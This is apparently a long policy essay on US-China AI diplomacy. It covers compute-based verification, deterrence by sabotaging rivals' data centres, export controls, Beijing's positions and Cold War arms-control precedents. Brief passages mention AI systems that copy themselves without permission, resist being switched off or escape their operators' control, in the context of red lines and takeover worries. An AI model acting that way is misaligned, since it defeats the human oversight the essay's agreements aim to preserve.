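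Managed competition and accommodation both become harder to enforce as training takes less compute. According to Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, called this bad news for any treaty based on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project is willing to publish research because it expects inspectors to watch every cluster large enough to use that research. Another user replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models but probably not the strongest.

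A rough calculation supports the worry. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 8,000 of them could do 10^26 in a year. With cooling, they would need about 11 megawatts, the power draw of a fairly small data centre. If better algorithms cut the compute required to a sixth, about 1,300 chips would be enough. They would use two megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital, and would be hard to spot by satellite. The institute's threshold is low enough to cover such a site, since 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But inspectors would have to search for clusters that fit in one room.

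A limit on training runs also would not stop people from finding better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 advances used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each one. He found that about half would have been possible with only eight H100s, and concluded that compute limits alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. Barnett helped write the institute's draft treaty, which bans some kinds of research as well as large training runs. The research ban would be much harder to verify, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. A halt based on chips could probably gain several years, but governments would have to keep lowering the limits.

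### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats, unlike the treaty proposals, which depend on consent. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Weeks earlier, as Transformer recounts, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper, however, argues that other powers would stop any country from winning.

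Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In it, a government that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage would sabotage the project. It might begin with a cyberattack that ruined a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Because each government expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments spell out how they would escalate and build large data centres far from cities. They also want governments to track chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

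The scheme depends on each side knowing what the other is doing, which satellite images alone cannot show. A government that relied on them could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Workload audits could reassure a nervous rival before it resorted to sabotage.

Deterrence of this kind would also do nothing to restrain two laboratories that advance side by side. Neither government would be about to dominate the other, so neither would have a reason to attack, but both laboratories could lose control of their systems.

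### Triolo's charge against compute governance

Paul Triolo thinks that risk advocates helped to create the rivalry that many of them now fear. In the 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he recalls that compute governance began with researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI. Its focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and by October 2022 it had become an export policy for containing the country. Triolo argues that this blocked a global safety regime, because no set of rules can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. He also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

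The history is largely right. Transformer names several people who linked AI risk research to the Biden administration's chip policy, including Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and Transformer's main funder, funded both RAND and the Georgetown University centre where some of the thinking took place. But Triolo also attributes the controls to the popularity of "choke point" technologies in Washington, and officials who cared nothing for AI risk had military reasons to want the controls. Risk advocates supplied part of the argument, but Washington might well have restricted chips without them.

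Triolo's claim about cooperation was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Since then, Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel while the controls remained in force. But none of their agreements limits what a laboratory may build, so the regime Triolo wanted still does not exist. The controls may be one reason, but both governments also want their companies to grow.

Anthropic's 2026 paper answers much of Triolo's case without naming him. Triolo describes the leading Chinese AI companies as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Anthropic replies that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both statements could be true, because an army can download an open-weight model without the developer's help.

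RAND's commentary proposes a way to cooperate without giving up the controls. It argues that safety research often makes AI more capable. Some discoveries about how models work internally, for example, have led to more efficient designs. RAND would therefore limit cooperation to subjects such as incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. China's three existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting, so American officials might learn from them.

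The commentary also partly supports Triolo. It discusses the same nuclear safety devices as McGuire, and finds that earlier contact between experts made it easier to cooperate with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. A policy that drives Chinese researchers away could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach.

Triolo leaves out another drawback of the controls. An agreement based on counting chips is easier to verify if the chips come from a few suppliers whose records both sides accept. The more China relies on its own factories, the more of its compute falls outside American records and location checks. If the United States had sold China chips with built-in location checks, it would know more about where they were. But the controls also keep China's total chip supply smaller, which makes a hidden project harder to supply. A government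 that wants a treaty, rather than to win, should care at least as much about tracking China's chips as about how many it has.

Some of Triolo's remedies would be easy for risk advocates to accept. He wants the United States and China to hold regular talks on advanced AI, and he would admit Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. But he also wants the whole industry to eventually publish its model weights, so that outsiders can see how close anyone is to a breakthrough. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use a model to design a virus would think this makes the danger much worse.

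### Parity between two unsafe developers

Restraint critics and risk advocates can support many of the same talks. In January 2025, RAND recommended incident reporting as a subject for such talks, and Amodei applauded the incident channel when the White House announced it. Many in both camps also doubt that an AI race would have a winner. But restraint critics mainly fear war and American overextension, while risk advocates fear the technology itself, whoever builds it.

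Suppose, for illustration, that an all-out race carries a 5 per cent chance of war, and that each of the two countries' laboratories has a separate 10 per cent chance of disastrously losing control of an AI. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 23 per cent. If the two governments accept rough parity and the risk of war falls to 1 per cent, but the laboratories go on as before, the total falls only to about 20 per cent. A restraint critic would see a great success because the risk of war has fallen by four-fifths, while a risk advocate would see hardly any improvement in the total.

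If parity also leads the laboratories to take more care, and each one's risk falls to 4 per cent, the total drops to about 9 per cent. The total is also about 9 per cent if the United States instead wins a long lead and uses it to reduce its own risk to 4 per cent, China never builds anything as dangerous, and the chance of war stays at 5 per cent. On these numbers, risk advocates have no general reason to prefer parity to primacy. They have to judge whether two equal rivals are more likely to slow down than one country with a long lead.

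Anthropic expects a close contest to make companies rush, while Tegmark expects the pursuit of a lead to make both sides cut corners. Both could be right. Two countries can be level because they have stopped trying to get ahead or because they are trying equally hard. Parity makes AI less dangerous only in the first case, and a risk advocate would want inspectors to confirm that both countries had stopped.

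Lonergan and Jensen doubt the AI race but favour light regulation at home, which a risk advocate would consider only half a solution. A restraint critic may object to enforcing a verified halt, which would need inspectors in every country with a sizeable cluster and someone to act when one of those countries refused to let them in. If that meant sabotaging a data centre in the Gulf, the United States would take on the kind of open-ended commitment that restrainers want it to avoid.

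## How Beijing has received these offers

Most of the alternatives to AI primacy assume that the United States and China are competitors who need rules, an idea that Chinese officials rejected for years. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, explained why at a March 2023 press conference, published as *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press* (2023). The Biden administration wanted "guardrails" so that it could compete harder with China without starting a war. According to China Daily, Qin replied that guardrails meant "China should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". He also compared the United States to a sprinter who trips the other runner instead of trying to run faster.

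If both governments agree that they are competing, Washington could call it ordinary competition to stop Nvidia from selling a chip to Alibaba, but a dangerous escalation when Beijing responds by cutting off a mineral that American factories need. Rules made on those terms would restrain the retaliation but not the act that provoked it. This is a fair objection to Rudd's framework, which treats chip controls as competition. It has less force against limits that bind both sides equally, such as human control of nuclear weapons, which Xi joined Biden in affirming 20 months after Qin spoke. Beijing objected mainly to the American description of the relationship and did not reject every guardrail.

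### The "strategic stability" formula

Beijing offered its own description of the relationship when Trump visited in May 2026. Xi announced that they had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he explained that cooperation should be the mainstay, competition should stay "within proper limits", differences should be manageable, and both countries should be able to expect peace. Xi wants the formula to guide relations for three years and beyond, which covers the rest of Trump's term. An essay from Fudan University's American studies centre contrasts it with the "tactical stability" after the presidents met in Busan in October 2025, which the essay calls a short and fragile truce.

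Wang Yi, the current foreign minister, gave a longer explanation the next day in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). Wang said relations "should not be defined by competition" but accepted that major powers do compete, and asked that they do so fairly. His position is much closer to Rudd's than Qin's was. But Rudd would allow any competition the two governments had not ruled out, whereas Wang's standard of fairness would let Beijing object to a new chip control even if it broke no specific agreement.

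The White House adopted the phrase but explained it differently. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" and lists sales of aircraft, beef and soybeans. It calls two new boards, one for trade and one for investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. It does not mention AI or Taiwan, although Xi had called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

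Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the two accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. She writes that Americans often use "strategic stability" to mean reducing risk between rivals, while Beijing also wants Washington to respect its core interests and stop treating the relationship mainly as strategic competition. Clarke (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, sees the phrase as a claim that China is America's equal in maintaining international order.

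At the September summit, the two sides added a word to the agreed basis for their relationship, making it "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*. Xinhua reported that Wang then explained the terms to reporters. He said that respect covers each country's political system and core interests, which for Beijing include Taiwan. Reciprocity, he said, means that neither country stands above the other, and fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage".

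Wang's definition of fairness is the closest a senior Chinese official has come in these exchanges to endorsing rough parity. A government that followed it could not pursue the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump set as America's goal. But the list of outcomes contains only the three words and does not commit Trump to Wang's definitions. The word "absolute" also leaves room for either country to seek a large lead.

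Some American analysts think the White House was careless to accept the phrase. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* warns that Beijing can now call any American policy it dislikes a violation of strategic stability, and may back the accusation with threats and retaliation. The chip rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen summit gave Beijing an obvious chance to do this. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides still had big disputes over AI chips and export controls. But in Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi complains about neither. That is one case, at a friendly summit that Xi was hosting, so the warning may still prove right.

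The two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the new relationship. The plan would have to list what each government will do, so its drafters may find it harder to rely on a phrase with two meanings.

### What Beijing asks for and what it offers

Chinese writers on AI most often ask for an end to the chip controls. Chen Xia, the columnist quoted in Asia Times, called access to technology and easier export controls the issues China "truly cares about" and predicted that the September talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". Scholars at Fudan University were more hopeful. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they expected the AI dialogue to take up export controls because trade negotiators had taken charge of it.

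Xi's own request was more polite. In a second statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also titled *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), on the September talks, Xi says that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI, "not guard against each other". Export controls are a way of guarding against China, so the remark is almost certainly a request to relax them. Beijing accepted the incident channel without that relief, so it does not make relief a condition of every agreement on AI.

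Beijing also constantly demands equal status. When a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the AI dialogue in May, he described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua. Tsinghua University's 2026 report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, opens with a similar description. Bessent, by contrast, said Washington could hold the talks because "we are in the lead".

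Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants, concludes from Bessent's remarks that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer for the first time. This goes too far, since Bessent spoke of "two AI superpowers" but also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Each government could thus present the talks at home as proof of what it already believed. China has more reason to worry about Bessent's proposal to put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official hearing that will suspect that the talks are meant to produce American rules for everyone.

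Beijing prefers to write global rules in larger bodies. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, says the two countries had taken the opposite positions two years earlier. A few weeks after the Security Council meeting, Xi proposed the organisation that became WAICO. But Chinese scholars would not send everything to the UN. In the pre-summit paper from Fudan University, Yao Xu and colleagues would keep crisis communication, military AI and emergencies between the two powers and leave the sharing of AI's benefits to wider bodies. That division would give China a special status alongside the United States on security and the support of many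 developing countries on nearly everything else.

In return, Beijing offers dialogue, joint efforts to prevent misuse, and a commitment to keep AI under human control. These are useful, but they require few concessions from China. At their three meetings in 2026, neither Xi nor Trump publicly offered to slow the development of AI or to let foreigners inspect his country's laboratories.

### Chips and minerals

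Beijing held most of the licensed H200s at its border, which suggests that getting American chips was not its top priority. Trump said in May that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Research assistants at Fudan University say in a paper that this explanation blames the buyer and ignores the conditions of sale.

They object to the American government's share of the revenue and to the rule that the chips must pass through the United States for testing, where they fear someone could tamper with the chips or install a backdoor. Accepting the terms would also mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. These objections are not official statements, but they are consistent with what Beijing did. The fear of tampering has some basis, since American senators have proposed that chips report their location to a server.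 AI safety advocates see this feature as a way to verify a treaty, but Chinese security officials may see it as a foreign device inside their country's most important computers.

Beijing's desire for self-reliance also explains much of its response. According to the Fudan paper, Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 model can run on several kinds of Chinese chip. If hundreds of thousands of H200s entered the market, some of those suppliers would lose orders.

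Washington could find out which motive matters more by dropping the payment and the American tests from a batch of licences. If Chinese customs officers still blocked the chips, Beijing's objection to the conditions was mostly an excuse. Until someone tries this, the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that Beijing wants the right to buy American technology without conditions and does not want to depend on it.

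China's treatment of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, weakens its complaint about export controls. The White House says China promised in May to address American concerns about shortages of four critical minerals, including yttrium and neodymium, and about Chinese limits on selling rare-earth processing equipment. Liu points out that China's main diplomatic account of the summit did not name rare earths.

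Each government uses its control of a scarce input to pressure the other. Beijing can argue that it did so in response, since the American chip controls of 2022 came well before the minerals dispute of 2025, but it cannot convincingly argue that export controls are wrong in principle. This mutual leverage improves the prospects for a bargain, because each side holds something the other needs, and the trade truce of 2025 showed that both will suspend a control in return for a similar step.

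### Beijing's controls on its own AI

Chinese officials have also begun to treat the country's AI as something to keep from foreigners. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials considered making the theft of AI technology a national security offence.

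A public proposal followed on 16 October. It would put 23 AI technologies on China's list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Some would be banned outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says these include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Officials called the revision routine and said it did not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

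The draft export controls distinguish between using a model and possessing it. A bank in Jakarta could keep sending questions to Alibaba's servers without a licence, but the controls would apply if Alibaba wanted to install a model containing restricted technology on the bank's own computers. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Beijing would let the present trade continue but give officials a chance to stop a particularly dangerous or valuable release.

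The public could comment on the October draft until 15 November, and the final rules may differ. In May, Mallaby told The Wire China he worried that Beijing might restrict a model as powerful as Mythos at home but tolerate the export of open versions, because they would cause more trouble in the West. The draft is some evidence against this, since it would regulate exports. The commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI as one reason for the proposal and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

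### How serious the concern about safety is

Mallaby's 30 or so conversations are the best-known evidence that people in China care about AI safety. They show that the concern exists, but not how common it is. His Chinese publisher arranged the visits to AI institutes and to companies such as Huawei and Ant Group. He was there to promote a biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who often talks about AI's dangers. Even if only one Chinese AI specialist in twenty worried about catastrophe, he could still have met plenty of them on such a tour.

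Mallaby's translator accepted that Chinese elites were discussing safety, but the translator's warning was about the Communist Party, where Mallaby's evidence is weakest. Mallaby met a university president who was advising one of the annual political meetings in Beijing and seemed to take safety seriously. The chief executive of a Chinese AI company also told him that the company might not be able to keep publishing its models' weights for much longer. That remark has held up well, given what Beijing proposed in October.

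Researchers in the two countries have a longer record of working together. As Li recounts in China Focus, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019 and have held twelve rounds. They have published a glossary to help officials check whether they mean the same thing by a term. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human permission. A Chinese network for research on AI safety, founded in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct ties to the government. Li observes that such ties give Chinese researchers more influence at home but make it harder for foreigners to tell an independent opinion from an official one.

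Xi encouraged open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai in July, but he also spoke about the risks. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and that he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some listeners concluded from the speech that Beijing had chosen openness whatever the danger. Webster disagrees and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

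Xi's statements are harder to interpret because Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security", and because "loss of control" can mean more than an AI that escapes its operators. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, an American researcher may think of a model that resists being switched off, while a Chinese censor may think of a chatbot that criticises the Party. Xi probably means both, since his government has reason to fear either.

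Beijing was most visibly alarmed in 2026 by Mythos, which officials feared Washington might use against China. That is a real concern about dangerous AI, but unlike fear of losing control of one's own models, fear of a rival's models is a reason to speed up rather than slow down. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, concluded that China should build its own Mythos. There is strong evidence that Beijing worries about cyberattacks and criminals, but much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders worry enough about an AI takeover to give up any progress, and the same could be said of Trump.

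### What each proposal would cost Beijing

| Proposal | Main cost to Beijing | How far Beijing had gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | Military limits near Taiwan while American chip controls continue | Accepted competition "within proper limits" |
| Mutual guardrails | Reports of embarrassing accidents and some openness about its armed forces | Agreed to an incident channel and, in principle, to a military memorandum |
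| Rough parity | No attempt at a decisive lead, and probably inspections to prove it | Rejected "absolute advantage" in words and offered no inspections |
| Technology spheres | Tolerance of neighbours that choose American AI | Founded WAICO with several countries that also want American chips |
| Looser chip controls | Dependence on hardware that Washington can test or cut off | Blocked most of the chips on offer |
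| Chips in exchange for safety rules | Limits on open-weight models, agreed with a rival | Drafted export limits of its own |

Transparency is generally riskier for the side that is behind. An inspector at Huawei's Horinger data centre could confirm that nobody there was training a forbidden model, but might also learn how many of the chips worked, how often they broke down and which building would be the best target for sabotage. Chinese inspectors could learn similar things at Colossus 2, but American companies have many more sites, so losing one would hurt them less. Beijing would be more likely to accept checks that reveal little, such as a sealed meter that shows only whether a site has exceeded an agreed limit on electricity use.

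Military openness raises a similar difficulty, because a weaker force can gain from an opponent's uncertainty about what it will do. This may help explain the Chinese army's coolness towards crisis procedures. A memorandum about who answers the telephone would do it little harm, but explaining which decisions its commanders leave to software would do a lot, since American planners could use the answer to look for weak points.

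Limits on open-weight models would hurt Chinese companies most directly. Webster lists benefits they get from publishing their work, including users around the world, attention from investors, talented recruits and perhaps customers for Chinese cloud services. Publishing a model also lets other people run it on their own chips, whereas a company that keeps its model private has to serve every customer itself. Chinese companies are short of chips for that, partly because of the American controls. The controls therefore make Beijing less willing to restrict open weights, the concession Mallaby most wants from it.

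## What Cold War détente shows

Détente was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, mainly from 1969 to 1979. The two governments did not trust each other and kept arming, but they signed agreements on weapons, trade and conduct at sea, and their leaders met regularly. Some of these agreements lasted for decades and others broke down within a few years. Both people who want guardrails with China and people who expect China to cheat often cite this record.

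### The hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between the White House and the Kremlin could take hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020), they chose teleprinters over a telephone so that leaders could read a message carefully instead of relying on a hurried interpreter. Operators tested the line every day, so each government would soon notice if the other stopped maintaining it.

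Washington and Moscow used their hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of June 1967, partly to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for a threat. Simon and Simon (2017) argue in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Moscow used it much more broadly than the two governments had intended in their 1963 agreement. Nobody can prove that the hotline prevented a war, but both governments thought it worth improving, and it was still in use on its fiftieth anniversary.

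The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the hotline as a reason to talk to Beijing about AI without signing anything. The hotline is an odd precedent for that, since a signed agreement set it up and made each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory. The AI incident channel still has no published terms of that kind.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more ambitious. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return could get help with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries do not divert material from reactors to bombs.

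Washington and Moscow first had to settle a dispute over American plans for a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) recounts how the two governments worked out an understanding between 1964 and 1966 that kept existing arrangements in Europe and denied West Germany nuclear weapons of its own, without either superpower giving up anything it already had.

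President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, and it has had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, and North Korea withdrew and built a bomb. China did not join until 1992, as McGuire reminded Mallaby when they debated a similar treaty for AI.

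The treaty is a good precedent for two powers that want to keep dangerous AI models from everyone else, but a poor one for limits on the powers themselves, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons and went on building more.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped into each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks on the other side's ships. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned mock attacks and required ships spying on a fleet to keep a safe distance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not restrict the size or weapons of either navy. Each captain could see whether the other was obeying the rules. Complaints went through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations met every year to discuss them.

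The agreement came under strain in 1980, just after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. The US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around one American ship, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how Pentagon officials considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to complain, so the delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

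John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these reviews, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents dropped off substantially in the agreement's first decade. Some still occurred, as in September 1983, when the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

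The United States and China have had similar arrangements since 1998, and the U.S. Naval Institute argues that these already contain the mechanisms that made the Soviet agreement work. But Beijing cancelled maritime safety meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, whereas the Soviet and American navies still met five months after the invasion of Afghanistan. Copying the Soviet agreement will not help much unless Beijing agrees to keep meeting during disputes.

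### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. A country with an effective defence might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so the treaty left both countries vulnerable. The treaty is the nearest precedent for rough parity, since each side gave up a possible route to a decisive advantage.

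Neither agreement allowed either country to send inspectors to the other. The two governments relied on what the texts called "national technical means", which mostly meant spy satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately to discuss suspected violations.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes the commission's record. In early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old missile launchers but had not finished dismantling 41 of them. Soviet officials admitted the delay before the Americans could complain. They promised to finish by 1 June and not to begin sea trials of any more replacement submarines until then, and they kept both promises.

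Soviet officials also complained that American crews were blocking their satellites' view of missile silos by working under shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The crews said the shelters were protection against the weather. Washington denied breaking the agreement but cut the shelters' size by almost half and later stopped using them. In both cases, the governments discussed something they could see and settled it without first agreeing about each other's motives.

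The commission could not fix a badly written rule. SALT I forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but Soviet negotiators refused to define "heavy". The Americans issued their own definition, which the Soviets expressly rejected. When Moscow deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the ones it replaced, Washington protested but had to concede that the deployment was not a violation. The two sides did not define the term until SALT II, seven years after SALT I.

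SALT I also limited launchers but not warheads. The United States put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union followed, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under the freeze. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns against treating such negotiations as purely cooperative, because governments also use them to compete. An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way if it limited the number of chips while better algorithms made each chip more useful.

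The worst violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was also the easiest to see. The United States announced in 1983 that it had found the radar under construction. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and the Federation of American Scientists puts this one about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

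Satellites therefore exposed the cheating, but it continued for six years. Reagan cited a pattern of violations when he stopped observing the SALT limits on offensive missiles in 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, a long time for an arms agreement, but ended in 2002 when the United States no longer thought the limit served its interests and withdrew to build missile defences.

### The Basic Principles and the Helsinki Final Act

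Three days after SALT I, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a declaration on the Basic Principles of relations between their countries. They promised restraint and agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with good relations. The declaration did not define such efforts, and neither government could have checked whether the other was making them.

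Americans expected Moscow to stop exploiting crises in poorer countries. Soviet officials thought they could go on supporting revolutionary movements, and took the declaration as an American promise to treat the Soviet Union as an equal. In the 1973 article *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Arbatov, Moscow's leading specialist on the United States, contrasted the declaration with the American "dogma" of military superiority. *Superpower Diplomacy*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations, concludes that the declaration put appearance before substance and was bound to disappoint.

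Wang Yi's phrase "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" closely resembles the wording of 1972. The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing will accuse each other of breaking such promises unless their action plan specifies the forbidden acts.

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 countries signed in 1975, combined broad principles with specific duties. Moscow wanted it because it recognised Europe's post-war borders. It also committed governments to respect human rights and to give notice of large military exercises.

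Even the Reagan administration, which was hostile to Moscow, found that the Soviet Union mostly did what the Helsinki Final Act required on military exercises, but little of what it only encouraged. According to Reagan's 1987 directive on Soviet violations, published as the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the Soviet Union had announced every exercise of 25,000 troops or more, as required, though it left out required details about one in 1981. It made no voluntary announcements of smaller exercises, and it invited foreign observers to only half of the exercises it announced.

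Soviet police arrested people who tried to monitor compliance with the human rights promises, so by the usual standard the promises failed. But they gave dissidents in Eastern Europe a text to quote against their governments, and ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* credits the promises with helping to end the Soviet empire. A vague promise can matter if people inside the country use it, though the effect may take many years.

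### Trading technology for restraint

The United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc throughout this period. They coordinated the embargo through COCOM, a committee founded in 1949, which kept lists of forbidden goods and had to approve exceptions unanimously. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies, and enforcement sometimes failed. In the early 1980s, a Japanese firm and a Norwegian one supplied machines that a Soviet shipyard could use to make quieter submarine propellers.

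Washington relaxed some controls during détente. For example, it let American companies equip a truck factory on the Kama River, and the Soviet army later used its trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan. By then Washington could not take the machines back. Still, the allies kept the embargo through every agreement of the 1970s and dissolved COCOM only in 1994. Moscow wanted the technology but signed SALT I without getting the embargo lifted, much as Beijing accepted the AI incident channel without relief from chip controls.

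The trade bargain of 1972 was a more direct attempt at exchange. Nixon promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, and his administration hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to behave with restraint. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then sponsored an amendment denying normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. It became law in January 1975, and its main purpose was to help Soviet Jews leave.

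Soviet officials had privately been willing to let more people emigrate. Jackson publicly announced a target of 60,000 a year, and Congress separately capped the loans the Soviet Union could receive. The Soviet government then rejected the whole trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders were hoping for better trade terms and for the Senate to approve SALT II.

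These figures don't isolate the amendment's effect, because the decline began before it passed. But they fit the view that Moscow would make concessions in the hope of a reward, but resist when it had to make them publicly for less than it had expected. Mallaby's proposed exchange of chips for AI safety rules could fail in the same way if Congress added a demand about Taiwan or human rights after the negotiators had finished.

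### Secret weapons and hurried tests

The agreements that worked best were mostly narrow, and each side could see whether the other complied. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that modest, clearly defined agreements to give notice of missile launches have lasted, whereas broad and intrusive systems have often failed. McDonnell adds that cooperation is more likely to develop and last if neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, and if leaders care about threats that are years away.

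A clear rule is not enough by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it had no inspection system. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

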